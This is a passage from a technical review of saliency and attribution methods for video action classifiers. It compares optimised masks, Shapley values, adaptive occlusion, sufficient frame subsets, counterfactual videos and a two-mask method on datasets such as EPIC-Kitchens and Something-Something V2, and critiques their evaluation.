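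Optimised masks could fail this test too, because their gradient depends partly on the picture itself. If blurring changes the rim of a plate by 0.4 and the wall behind it by 0.01, the rim has 40 times as much influence on the mask, even if the network is random and equally sensitive to both. The smoothness and area terms can then turn the edges into a compact region around the plate.

Fong and colleagues ran this test on their masks for photographs, but Li and colleagues and Vasu and colleagues do not report it for their video masks. However, Vasu and colleagues' results show that a mask can depend partly on the clip instead of the classifier. For Something-Something V2, their loss includes a term that rewards frame masks for selecting frames with a lot of movement, measured without the classifier. On 50 clips, the correlation between the mask and the amount of movement was 0.37 with this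 term and −0.21 without it. A mask that follows the movement in a clip is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses that movement.

Passing the test can also mean very little, since the area penalty can outweigh a random network's tiny score. With 1,000 classes, a random network gives each class a probability of about 0.001. In the 2017 deletion loss, hiding ten of the 784 mask cells adds a penalty of 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, which is the most the score could fall. The best mask is therefore almost empty, whatever the picture contains, and the method passes because this mask differs from the trained network's. A mask with a fixed area gives a fairer comparison because it must cover the same area for both networks.

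The result of the randomisation test also depends on the similarity measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image transformer, and the maps from before and after randomisation scored as more similar on Pearson correlation, which compares values, than on rank correlation, which compares only their order.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result also depends on the pictures used. If a photograph contains one prominent object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both mark it. The paper therefore combines several objects in one picture and trains separate networks for different tasks, such as naming a shape or a digit. On this test, guided backpropagation also passed, because its maps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from those for a random network. Failing the original test therefore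 does not prove that a method ignores the weights. A similar test for video could put two moving objects in each clip and train a separate network to recognise each one.

### Agreement with human boxes

Suppose a network recognises basketball from the player in 60 clips out of 100 and from the backboard in the other 40. If the boxes surround the players, a perfectly faithful map scores 60% in the pointing game. A person detector that doesn't use the network can reach 100%.

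Real video classifiers also use the background, as the earlier backboard and diving examples showed. One method's maps can also agree better with human annotations than another's without having more effect on the score. On UCF101-24 with the ResNet50-LSTM, excitation backprop and STEP both had an insertion score of 0.57, but they hit the box in 39.3% and 53.1% of clips, respectively. STEP's higher hit rate is not evidence that it found more influential pixels, and neither number is enough to prove which method's maps are more faithful.

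Some researchers still use agreement with human annotations to support claims of faithfulness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) evaluates image maps with ROAD but also counts the pointing game and overlap with object outlines and boxes as evidence of faithfulness. These measures are more meaningful if a separate experiment has shown that the classifier uses the object. For video, researchers could include only clips where covering the person changes the classifier's answer and covering the background does not.

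People also expect certain moments to matter. Vasu and colleagues found that their frame masks for *wash* kept an average of only 0.8 of 8 frames, while the classifier was about 90% confident. This may be because the classifier recognises washing from a sink or running water, rather than from the movement a person might expect it to use. They propose testing this hypothesis by replacing every frame with a copy of the most important one. If the confidence stays high, the classifier does not need the movement. They do not report the result, and the average comes from only five clips.

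### Checks for a single clip

A user with access to the classifier's weights can test a mask for most of these problems. Computing ten more masks takes about two minutes at the speed Vasu and colleagues report for TSM.

1. Compare the class scores for the original clip, a clip with everything replaced, the selected part alone and the rest alone. Scores of 0.90, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10 would mean that the mask contains most of the evidence. If the rest alone also scores 0.85, there is enough evidence outside the mask too. The selected part can also fail by itself: on Something-Something V2 with TSM, the frames selected by Vasu and colleagues' masks preserved the prediction in only 13% of clips.

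2. If the rest scores highly, keep the selected part hidden and optimise a new mask on what remains. Under the "or" rule, this finds frame 9 after frame 3. Repeat until no mask keeps the score high. The resulting list may still be incomplete, because sufficient regions can overlap.

3. Optimise the mask again from different random starting values and with different area budgets. Compare the masks by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. Two unrelated masks that each cover a share *a* of the clip have an overlap of about *a*/(2 − *a*). This is 5% for masks that cover a tenth of the clip but 49% for masks that cover 66%, the average for STEP on EPIC-Kitchens with TSM in Vasu and colleagues' tests. An overlap of 50% therefore indicates stability only if the masks are small.

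4. Apply the mask to a clip of a different class, with the same kind of replacement content. If the score for the original class rises clearly above its value for the unmasked second clip, the outline or the way it moves may be supplying evidence. Try this with several clips, since one may happen to contain a similar object.

5. Randomise the classifier's weights, starting with the output layer, and optimise the mask again with the same area. If this mask overlaps with the original as much as two masks for the trained classifier overlap with each other, the content of the clip and the penalties probably determine the mask more than the trained weights do.

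6. Use the mask to predict the effect of an edit, then make the edit. If the mask selects a backboard, cover the backboard in one copy of the clip and the player in another. The score should fall more in the first copy, whichever of the two a person would have marked.

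## 2020 to 2026: finding decisive frames without optimising a mask

An optimised mask doesn't show how much each frame contributes, or whether a hidden frame was useless or harmful. Several other methods alter the clip in many ways and use the classifier's scores to work this out, or to find several groups of frames that are each sufficient for the decision. Most of these methods need no gradients.

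### Frame Shapley values

Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, asked how much each frame adds to a class score. They used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's reward fairly among its members. A frame's marginal contribution is the change in the score when it joins a set of other frames. Its Shapley value averages these contributions, first over all sets of the same size and then over the sizes. For frame i in a clip of n frames, with |S| for the number of frames in the set S, this gives

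φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain frame i.

Suppose a clip of *put-down plate* has three frames: the plate in the air, the hand letting go, and the hand reaching for a cup. A classifier might give these made-up scores:

| Frames shown | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
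| Score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The contributions follow by subtraction:

| Frame | Added to nothing | Added to one other frame, average | Added to both others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.60 | (0.40 + 0.50)/2 = 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0 | (−0.10 − 0.10)/2 = −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Before rounding, the Shapley values add up to 0.70, the full clip's score minus the score without any frames. Price and Damen use each class's share of the training data as its score without frames. Frame 3's negative value shows that it lowers the score. A preservation mask would also hide frame 3, but it would hide a frame with no effect too, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.

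Shapley values show less about how frames work together. Two frames each get half the credit both when either one is enough and when the classifier needs both. Averaging a frame's contribution separately for each set size can distinguish these cases, because the frame contributes mostly when added to small sets if either is enough, and to large sets if both are needed. Price and Damen found that the average contribution fell steadily as the sets grew, which suggests a lot of redundant evidence. But part of this decline comes from how their model averages its results, because one more frame changes a long clip's average less than a short clip's.

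They needed this model because most video classifiers accept only a fixed number of frames. Filling the gaps with copies might have distorted the classifier's output, so they trained a separate small network for each length from one to eight frames. To score a set of frames, they run these networks on its subsets and average the results so that every length counts equally. The networks use features extracted from each frame by a Temporal Relational Network (TRN), a classifier that compares frames in order. The computationally heavy image network therefore runs only once per frame.

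The Shapley values explain this combined model's decisions, not those of an existing 3D network that takes exactly 16 frames. Price and Damen also tested TSN, which accepts clips of any length because it averages the scores of single frames.

In eight-frame clips from Something-Something V2, four frames on average lowered TRN's score for the correct class. Removing the four lowest-ranked frames raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% for Grad-CAM's ranking and 7% for integrated gradients. TRN kept its accuracy even with six of the eight frames removed. But the ranking uses the correct label, as Price and Damen point out, so these gains aren't available for an unlabelled clip.

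The choice of method mattered more for TRN than for TSN. The correlation between Shapley values and Grad-CAM was 0.56 on TRN and 0.89 on TSN. This makes sense because frames interact in TRN, while TSN only averages them.

Computing exact values from all 65,536 sets of frames in a 16-frame clip took 6.79 seconds with TRN, because only the small networks had to run for each set. Longer videos need sampling, which reduced the number of evaluations for one 49-frame video from about 10^14 to 49,000. In a test on 16-frame clips, sampling less than 19% of the sets gave values that correlated at 0.99 with the exact ones.

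### An occluding patch that follows motion

Frame Shapley values don't show where in a frame the evidence lies. Sliding a grey patch over the clip does, but a patch in a fixed position soon uncovers a moving object. In 2023, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, made the patch follow the object:

1. Place a point every 8 pixels on the first frame, which gives 196 points at 112 by 112 pixels.
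2. Move each point from frame to frame using optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved. Stop if the point leaves the frame.
3. Hide a square of 16 by 16 pixels around the point in every frame, so that the squares form a tube through the clip.
4. Merge each tube with those whose movements are most similar, so that one mask can cover most of a moving person.
5. Run the classifier once per merged tube and average the masks, each weighted by the score it left standing, as in RISE.

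A faster version estimates the scores instead of computing them. To first order, hiding a tube lowers the score by the gradient times the difference between the original and replacement pixels, summed over the hidden pixels. The same product is used to update an optimised mask. One forward and one backward pass provide the gradient for all 196 tubes. Uchiyama and colleagues replace hidden pixels with an average of the surrounding area and compute further gradients for tubes whose estimated effect is unusually large or small. The estimate can still fail if the score stays near 1 until a tube covers the whole object, because the gradient on the intact clip is then close to zero.

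They compared the methods on 3,783 test clips from UCF101, and used the subset with human-drawn boxes for the pointing game. The scores below are for a version of R(2+1)D, and the times are for R3D, which uses full 3D convolutions:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.687 | 67.6% | 0.02 |
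| Fixed patch | 0.204 | 0.658 | 72.0% | 4.76 |
| STEP | 0.147 | 0.597 | 69.2% | 18.71 |
| Adaptive occlusion | 0.180 | 0.702 | 78.5% | 0.73 |
| Adaptive occlusion, estimated | 0.215 | 0.624 | 73.6% | 0.44 |

Adaptive occlusion was about 26 times as fast as STEP and did better on everything except deletion. The estimate cut the running time by less than half and made both AUC scores worse. Merging the tubes made little difference, since single tubes reached 78.3% in the pointing game. Following motion may not fully explain the lead over the fixed patches, because they lasted 8 frames and the tubes lasted up to 16. A tube that stays in place for the whole clip would be a fairer comparison.

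The printed formula for the map is also flawed. For each pixel, it sums the scores from all masks that leave that pixel visible and divides by the total number of masks, so a pixel that no tube ever hides gets the highest possible value, whether or not the classifier uses it.

### Six image methods adapted to video

In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) criticise regions that follow optical flow from the first frame, because they work poorly for objects that enter later and span the whole clip, which gives every frame the same importance. For a sliding patch, they instead propose a box with a fixed length in time, which can also cope with cuts and camera movement.

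REVEX is a framework that breaks removal-based explanation into separate choices, such as how to divide the clip into regions, which regions to remove together, how many altered clips to test and what to put in the gaps. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used it to adapt six methods:

- Occlusion sensitivity and LOCO remove one region at a time.
- Univariate predictors keep one region at a time.
- LIME and RISE remove about half the regions at random. LIME then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of the visible regions, to the scores.
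- Kernel SHAP removes varying numbers of regions and estimates their Shapley values.

Removing one region at a time misses evidence that also appears in another region, and keeping one at a time misses regions that matter only in combination. Testing random combinations can detect both kinds of evidence but takes many more runs of the classifier. LIME's public code uses 1,000 runs for a photograph by default, and video generally needs more unless the regions are larger.

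Video LIME did best on deletion and insertion, with deletion scores up to 31% lower and insertion scores up to 30% higher than the other methods. Video RISE had the smallest average drop in class probability, 10% lower than the other methods. All six methods matched poorly with boxes drawn by people. The best pointing-game result was 53%, and measures of overlap stayed below 20%. None of the six optimises a mask, so this comparison doesn't show whether optimised or random masks work better on video either.

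### Sufficient frame subsets

Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, described a search for several separate groups of frames that each preserve the classifier's answer. A group is sufficient if showing it alone lowers the probability of the predicted class by at most 10% of its original value. For example, if the full clip scores 0.80, the group must score at least 0.72.

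The search starts with all the frames and tries removing each one. It drops the frame whose removal leaves the highest score and repeats this with the rest. It then adds frames back in reverse order of removal until the score is high enough. To find another group, it hides the first group and starts again. Ranking 16 frames takes 16 + 15 + … + 2 = 135 runs. If every group has three frames, the second ranking takes 90 runs and the third 54.

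Copies of the nearest earlier visible frame replace the hidden frames, much as in a freeze mask. If only frames 3 and 12 are visible, the classifier receives eleven copies of frame 3 followed by five of frame 12. With a group of one frame, it therefore receives a still picture.

Wijayasingha tested R3D-18 and MC3-18, which mixes 2D and 3D convolutions, on UCF101. TimeSformer and V-JEPA 2, an attention network pre-trained on video without labels, classified 1,044 clips from Something-Something V2. The first measure was the insertion AUC for whole frames:

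| Ranking method | MC3-18 | R3D-18 | V-JEPA 2 | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subsets | 0.764 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.657 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.737 | 0.543 | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.597 | 0.591 | 0.477 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.657 | 0.555 | 0.573 | 0.463 |
| Random order | 0.657 | 0.556 | 0.572 | 0.460 |

The search has a large advantage here because it chooses the order to keep the score as high as possible, which is almost what the insertion test measures. The Shapley values did no better than a random order, although they had clearly beaten Grad-CAM in Price and Damen's test. The approximation may have used too few samples.

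On MC3-18, the average group had 1.1 of 16 frames, and accuracy was 84% on the selected frames against 85% on full clips, so a single frame was usually enough on UCF101. TimeSformer needed 2.8 of its 8 frames. The sizes for R3D-18 and V-JEPA 2 are less certain, because the table lists identical averages for both networks at every threshold. Another table, on how well the groups preserve the prediction, has identical rows for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, so at least one of those rows must be wrong too.

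Wijayasingha also reports that networks with a higher number of sufficient groups per clip tend to be more accurate. V-JEPA 2 averaged 3.6 groups and reached 67% accuracy, while TimeSformer averaged 1.9 and reached 48%. But V-JEPA 2 received twice as many frames, which leaves room for more separate groups, so comparing these two networks gives only weak evidence for the link.

The groups are more useful for studying single errors. V-JEPA 2 misclassified a clip of *pretending to put something into something* as *stuffing something into something*. The groups for the wrong answer came mainly from early in the clip. A group for the correct answer included the person taking the object back out, and showing the network only the frames selected for that answer raised its probability from 0.09 to 0.91. The network could therefore recognise the pretence from those frames, but the other frames outweighed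 them.

### Shapley values for keyframes

Neighbouring frames often contain nearly the same evidence, so Shapley values divide the credit among them and make each one look unimportant. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) groups such frames before computing Shapley values. It tries replacing frames 1 and 2 with two copies of either frame and keeps the better choice. It then tries to extend the group to frame 3, and so on, until the classifier's margin (the raw score of the top class minus the average of the next three) falls too far. One keyframe represents each group, and computing exact Shapley values for five keyframes requires only 2⁵ = 32 sets.

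At one threshold, this reduced UCF101 clips to an average of 4.5 keyframes on R3D, and the predicted class stayed the same in 98.3% of clips. For V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something V2, the average was 6.4 keyframes, and the class stayed the same in 90.5% of clips. In the other 9.5%, the Shapley values are computed from a reduced clip that the network classifies differently from the original.

Wijayasingha then removed keyframes one at a time and measured the area under the probability curve. A good ranking gives a large area when the least important keyframes go first and a small area when the most important go first:

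| Ranking method | UCF101, least important first | UCF101, most important first | Something-Something, least important first | Something-Something, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyframe Shapley values | 0.725 | 0.646 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| Frame Shapley values | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.516 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.471 | 0.439 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.471 | 0.477 |

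The test favours the keyframe method because it removes whole groups, and Wijayasingha averaged the other methods' values within each group. The frame Shapley values still beat occlusion and Grad-CAM, so their failure in the other 2026 experiment looks even more like a problem with the approximation.

Both works criticise Play Fair for explaining a substitute model, and fill gaps with copied frames so that they can use the original classifier. In each, copied frames changed the network's internal features less than black frames did. This doesn't prove that copies remove evidence better, since copying a nearly identical neighbour may remove almost nothing.

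### Changing the clip instead of hiding parts of it

Suppose a classifier recognises which way a square moves, and the square in a clip moves down. A mask can show that the classifier needs the square, but it could look much the same for an otherwise identical clip in which the square moves left. A counterfactual video instead shows what would have to change for the classifier to answer "left". Here, the square would start in the same place but move left.

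*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) generates such videos with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a clip in several steps. The model also takes the first frame of the original clip as input. With that frame fixed, the starting noise determines the rest of the video, so the method optimises the noise in two stages. The first stage usually brings the generated clip close to the original. The second changes the clip until the classifier gives the target answer, while a penalty keeps its colour statistics similar to the original's.

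The test classifiers were versions of the Video Swin Transformer, an attention network. The generated clips produced the target answer in 97% of cases for moving shapes and 99% for facial expressions. An ordinary adversarial attack reached 100% on facial expressions and changed the pictures far less, but its changes were meaningless noise. A high success rate and a small change are therefore not enough to show that a counterfactual explains anything.

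For the class *kicking*, the generated people stepped backwards without kicking. Wang and colleagues found that many training clips showed one person kicking while another moved back to avoid it. They conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise the backward movement. A blur mask might have highlighted the second person without showing what about that person mattered. However, the diffusion model had learned from the same training data, and this movement may simply be easy for it to generate. Running the classifier on real clips of people stepping backwards would test the conclusion further.

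A counterfactual doesn't show which original frames were sufficient or necessary. It also can't reveal evidence, such as a basketball court, that would require a different first frame.

### What each method costs

The table compares the cost for a 16-frame clip, except in the last row, where the generated clips have 33 or 65 frames. "Runs" means runs of the classifier or, for frame Shapley values, the number of frame sets to score:

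| Method | Runs | Gradients | Detail in space | Detail in time | Interactions between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pixel mask | Hundreds or more, forward and backward | Yes | Pixels or a coarse grid | Single frames | Finds one combination |
| Frame Shapley values, exact | 65,536 | No | None | Single frames | Averages over all combinations |
| Adaptive occlusion | 196 | Only for the estimate | Squares of 16 by 16 pixels | Almost none | Hides an object in all frames together |
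| Video LIME or RISE | Often thousands | No | Regions | Groups of frames | Averages over random combinations |
| Sufficient frame subsets | 135 for the first group | No | None | Single frames | Tests frames together, but not every combination |
| Keyframe Shapley values | About 30 for grouping, then 32 for five keyframes | No | None | Groups of frames | Averages over all combinations of groups |
| Counterfactual video | About 1,500, forward and backward | Yes, also through the generator | Pixels | Single frames | Can change the whole movement |

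Running time varies greatly between methods. The counterfactual method runs its diffusion model about 12,000 times, and Wang and colleagues needed about two hours on a data-centre graphics card for a four-second clip. At the speed Uchiyama and colleagues measured for R3D, testing all 65,536 subsets of the frames in a 16-frame clip would take about four minutes, much longer than with Price and Damen's small networks.

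Scoring all 256 sets of frames from an eight-frame clip would take about one second at that speed. From these scores, a user can calculate the exact Shapley values, every smallest sufficient group and every smallest group whose removal changes the answer, using simple arithmetic. The user then doesn't have to choose between these methods for whole frames, although the results still depend on what replaces the removed frames.

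## 2026: separate masks for where and when

Testing all 256 sets of frames in an eight-frame clip shows which moments matter but not which pixels. A single mask over space and time covers both, but its one number for each pixel of each frame doesn't show why that pixel matters. Suppose the mask marks a plate in frame 3. It would look the same whether the decision depends only on a plate appearing somewhere in the clip, which frame 3 shows most clearly, or on the plate being lower in frame 3 than in frame 2.

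Vasu and colleagues therefore optimise an appearance mask, which shows where the evidence is, together with a motion mask, which shows when it occurs. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) also object that saliency maps mix movement with its surroundings. Their method, DANCE, predicts actions from separate concepts for movement and context. This requires retraining the classifier, whereas Vasu and colleagues' masks work on a frozen model.

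### How the two masks alter a clip

The appearance mask has a value for every pixel of every frame, enlarged from a 32 by 32 grid per frame. The motion mask has one value per frame. They change the clip in three steps:

1. Blend every frame with a blurred copy of itself, according to the appearance mask.
2. Keep the frames whose motion value is above 0.5.
3. Replace every other frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, including that frame's blurred areas.

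TSM classifies one clip from EGTEA Gaze+ as *pour water*. The motion mask keeps the fourth and seventh of the clip's eight frames, so the classifier receives frames 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 7, 7, 7. Both kept frames show a hand working the tap above a pot.

Vasu and colleagues write that such copies reduce movement to exactly zero. That is true if the mask keeps a single frame, but here a jump from frame 4 to frame 7 remains, and the classifier may use it. The motion mask also responds to what a frame shows. If frame 7 had the only clear view of the tap, replacing it would remove the tap as well as the movement, as with the freeze masks of 2020.

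### A gradient for a yes-or-no choice

Keeping or replacing a frame is a yes-or-no choice, so the gradient is usually zero, as with the reverse operation of 2020. Vasu and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the yes-or-no choice when the classifier runs but computes the gradient as if the choice were gradual. At a motion value of 0.4, for example, the classifier receives only the copy. The gradient still depends on the difference between the original frame and the copy, so the optimiser can learn that the original would raise the score.

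The choice of which frame to copy works similarly. With m_j for the motion value of frame j, its weight as a replacement for frame i is

exp(−(i − j)²/8) × m_j,

divided by the sum of these products over all the other frames. In the *pour water* clip, frame 5 is one step from frame 4 and two steps from frame 7. If the motion values of the two kept frames are 1 and the rest are 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.61 before division, or 59% and 41% after it. A weighted average would show a ghost image, so the classifier receives only frame 4, while the gradient uses both weights.

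The gradient is therefore an approximation. Vasu and colleagues prove that the hard and soft versions of a replaced frame differ by at most (1 − Δ) × δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest weights and δ is the largest difference between the winning frame and another candidate. They claim that the difference between the two versions shrinks to zero as the mask values approach 0 or 1, but for frame 5, Δ is only 0.19 even with motion values of exactly 0 and 1, and the soft version still contains 41% of frame 7. They acknowledge in their appendix that sharpening the mask does not push Δ all the way to 1. The approximation is less reliable when the kept frames look different, which is when the choice between them matters most.

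### The loss function

For a classifier that predicts a verb and a noun separately, the loss is:

−log p(noun) − log p(verb) + λ_A × appearance area + λ_M × motion area + λ_S × roughness + λ_D × separation.

The logarithms give the optimiser a useful gradient at the start, when the masks hide most of the clip and the probabilities are low. If p is 0.01, the derivative of p with respect to the class's raw score is p(1 − p) = 0.0099, while the derivative of log p is 1 − p = 0.99.

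The roughness term is STEP's ellipsoid penalty with a kernel 31 pixels wide and 3 frames long. If it uses STEP's formula for the ellipsoid, 709 of the kernel's 711 pixels are in the middle frame, so the penalty connects pixels within a frame but hardly links one frame's mask to the next.

**The area penalty.** STEP's penalty is symmetric, so a mask that is smaller than the budget costs as much as one that is too large. Vasu and colleagues penalise only values that exceed the template. Take a mask with the ten values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and six zeros, and a budget of 0.5:

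| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted mask values | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 (five times) |
| Template | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Symmetric: squared difference | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| One-sided: squared excess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The symmetric penalty is the average of the squared differences, 2.5/10 = 0.25, and it pushes the third, fourth and fifth values towards 1 even if those pixels contain no evidence. The one-sided penalty is 0. With a budget of 0.2, the values 0.2 and 0.1 exceed the template, so the one-sided penalty is (0.04 + 0.01)/10 = 0.005.

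**The separation penalty.** The classifier never receives the original content of a replaced frame, so an appearance mask on that frame has no effect. To discourage it, the separation penalty averages

appearance value × (1 − motion value)

over all pixels. A pixel with an appearance value of 0.8 contributes 0.72 in a frame with a motion value of 0.1, and 0.08 in a frame with a motion value of 0.9.

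The optimiser can reduce this penalty by hiding the pixel or by keeping the frame, so a term meant to separate the masks also affects how many frames are kept. This probably explains why λ_D has more influence than any other setting. On Something-Something V2, the motion mask collapsed when λ_D was very small. Raising λ_D from 1 to 50 increased the motion insertion AUC from 0.042 to 0.431, and the share of clips whose selected frames preserved the prediction from 4% to 64%.

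### Noun and verb supervision

Vasu and colleagues intend the noun score to train the appearance mask and the verb score to train the motion mask. But the loss adds the two scores, and both depend on the same altered clip, so either score can change either mask. They measured this leakage on 200 EGTEA clips by dividing the gradient from the wrong score by the gradient from the intended one. A ratio of 0 would mean no leakage. The median was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, so in a typical clip the noun score influenced the motion mask more than the verb score did.

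Vasu and colleagues also replaced the separate noun and verb terms with one blended confidence on 50 EGTEA clips. Deletion AUC, where lower is better, rose from 0.128 to 0.152 for appearance and from 0.234 to 0.285 for motion. Both insertion scores improved, and the motion mask grew from about 27% of the frames to 36%. The separate terms therefore have a modest effect, part of which may come from the difference in mask size. A stricter test, which they leave to future work, would block the gradient between the noun score and the motion mask, and between the verb score and the appearance mask.

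Because of the leakage, users can't tell from a mask's name why a mark is there. For example, a mark may be in the appearance mask because it helps the classifier recognise the verb.

### Optical flow for single-label models

Something-Something V2 has one label per clip, such as *pushing something from left to right*, so there are no separate noun and verb scores. Vasu and colleagues instead add a term that compares the motion mask with the amount of optical flow in each frame:

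1 − cos(motion mask, flow).

The cosine is 1 if the mask values are proportional to the flow and 0 if the mask keeps only frames without movement. It is also higher for large masks when movement is spread through the clip. If all eight frames contain equal movement, keeping them all gives a cosine of 1 and a penalty of 0. Keeping one gives a cosine of 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 and a penalty of 0.65, even if the classifier's decision depends only on that frame.

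An experiment on 50 clips is consistent with this. With the flow term, the motion mask kept 67.1% of the frames, and the selected frames preserved the prediction in 46.5% of clips. Without it, the mask kept 37.7% of the frames, which preserved the prediction in 17.5% of clips. The flow term has a large effect on the map, although it contains no information about the classifier.

In the main experiment on 200 clips, which is supposed to include the flow term, the motion mask kept only 22.1% of the frames, and those frames preserved 13% of predictions. A different sample of clips is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in mask size, so the two experiments may have used different settings. The 13% may be low partly because of those settings rather than a limit of the method.

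### Results on the kitchen videos

The main comparison uses frozen TSM and TimeSformer classifiers on 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens, 400 from EGTEA and 200 from Something-Something V2. Vasu and colleagues compare their method with STEP and extremal perturbations, both in their original form and with a motion mask that Vasu and colleagues added. They also test a version of their own method that differs only in using a single mask over space and time.

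They score the masks separately. The appearance test restores or blurs pixels and tracks the noun, while the motion test restores or replaces frames and tracks the verb. These are the appearance results on EPIC-Kitchens with TSM. The last two columns give the share of clips in which the selected pixels alone preserve the answer, and in which hiding those pixels changes it:

| Method | Pixels kept | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Selected pixels preserve the answer | Hiding them changes the answer |
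|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two masks | 10.3% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 97% | 44% |
| Single mask, same procedure | 21.1% | 0.59 | 0.22 | 99% | 28% |
| STEP | 66.1% | 0.57 | 0.23 | 94% | 55% |
| STEP with a motion mask | 70.2% | 0.58 | 0.20 | 89% | 87% |
| Extremal perturbations | 50.4% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 58% | 30% |
| Extremal perturbations with a motion mask | 50.0% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 54% | 57% |

The two-mask method has the smallest masks, and the pixels it selects nearly always preserve the answer. Its motion mask keeps 24.5% of the frames and has a deletion score of 0.21, against 0.50 for extremal perturbations with a motion mask and 0.62 for STEP with one. With TSM, the two-mask method has the lowest deletion score on all three datasets for motion and on both kitchen datasets for appearance. But extremal perturbations with a motion mask do better for appearance on Something-Something V2, with 0.08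 against 0.11. With TimeSformer, the two-mask method has the lowest score in every comparison.

Some of the other claims are too broad. Vasu and colleagues conclude that, for both appearance and motion, hiding the content their method selects changes the classifier's answer more often than with other methods. The table contradicts this for appearance, and STEP also does better on the other two datasets with TSM. The motion result holds for TSM on all three datasets, but not for TimeSformer on Something-Something V2.

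This measure can't test whether a mask contains *only* the evidence, although they also describe it that way. If a mask covers the whole clip, hiding its content leaves only blur, so the answer usually changes, however much irrelevant content the mask includes. The high value for STEP with a motion mask is therefore not surprising, because that mask selects 70% of the pixels.

Optimising both masks takes 11.7 seconds per kitchen clip with TSM, against 11.4 for STEP, 10.3 for extremal perturbations and 7.3 for the single mask. Clips from Something-Something V2 take 18.1 seconds each. Processing eight clips together reduces the time per kitchen clip to about 2 seconds.

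### Which part of the method helps

Vasu and colleagues started with STEP on EGTEA and added their changes one at a time. The one-sided area penalty lowered the appearance deletion score only from 0.56 to 0.52. Adding the separation penalty lowered it to 0.21 and lowered the motion deletion score from 0.48 to 0.08. Hard frame selection lowered the appearance deletion score further, to 0.16, but raised the motion deletion score slightly, to 0.10, and lowered the appearance insertion score from 0.96 to 0.85.

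Most of the improvement in deletion thus came from the separation penalty. However, the appearance test can favour methods with a motion mask in deletion. According to its description, the test keeps frames outside the motion mask frozen throughout, although the printed formula omits this step. Freezing frames can lower the score before the test blurs any pixels, which reduces the deletion AUC even if the method ranks pixels no better. It can also reduce the insertion AUC, because the clip never fully regains its movement.

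The baselines support this explanation. With TSM, adding a motion mask to STEP or extremal perturbations lowered the appearance deletion score in all six comparisons. For extremal perturbations on Something-Something V2, the score improved from 0.14 to 0.08 even though the masks got worse, with the share of clips whose selected pixels preserved the answer dropping from 83% to 53%.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score removes some of this effect, because freezing can lower both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its main measure for image maps. For the TSM results, it gives:

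| Method | Pixels, EPIC-Kitchens | Pixels, EGTEA | Pixels, Something-Something | Frames, EPIC-Kitchens | Frames, EGTEA | Frames, Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two masks | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Single mask, same procedure | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| STEP | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| STEP with a motion mask | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
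| Extremal perturbations | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.18 | – | – | – |
| Extremal perturbations with a motion mask | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The two-mask method is clearly ahead for pixels only on EGTEA. It is far ahead for frames on every dataset, but the methods it is compared with are weak there, because the motion masks that Vasu and colleagues added to the older methods keep 62% to 90% of the frames and hardly rank them. A difference near zero means restoring frames in the mask's order works about as well as restoring them in the opposite order. A search through all 256 sets of frames would be a harder comparison.

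### STEP with oversized masks

STEP kept between 56% and 79% of the pixels in the TSM experiments. Li and colleagues, who designed STEP, used much smaller masks. In 2020, they set their masks to keep 2% to 20% of the pixels for their convolutional network and 5% to 30% for their recurrent one. In 2021, they used 5% to 20% for both networks and found that the class probability stopped rising at around 20%.

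Vasu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Appendix B.10 lists pixel budgets for their own method (20% on EPIC-Kitchens, 53% on EGTEA and 60% on Something-Something V2) but none for STEP or extremal perturbations. If STEP had the same 20% budget on EPIC-Kitchens, its symmetric penalty failed to enforce it, since the masks covered 66.1%. If STEP had a larger budget, the difference in mask sizes mostly reflects that choice.

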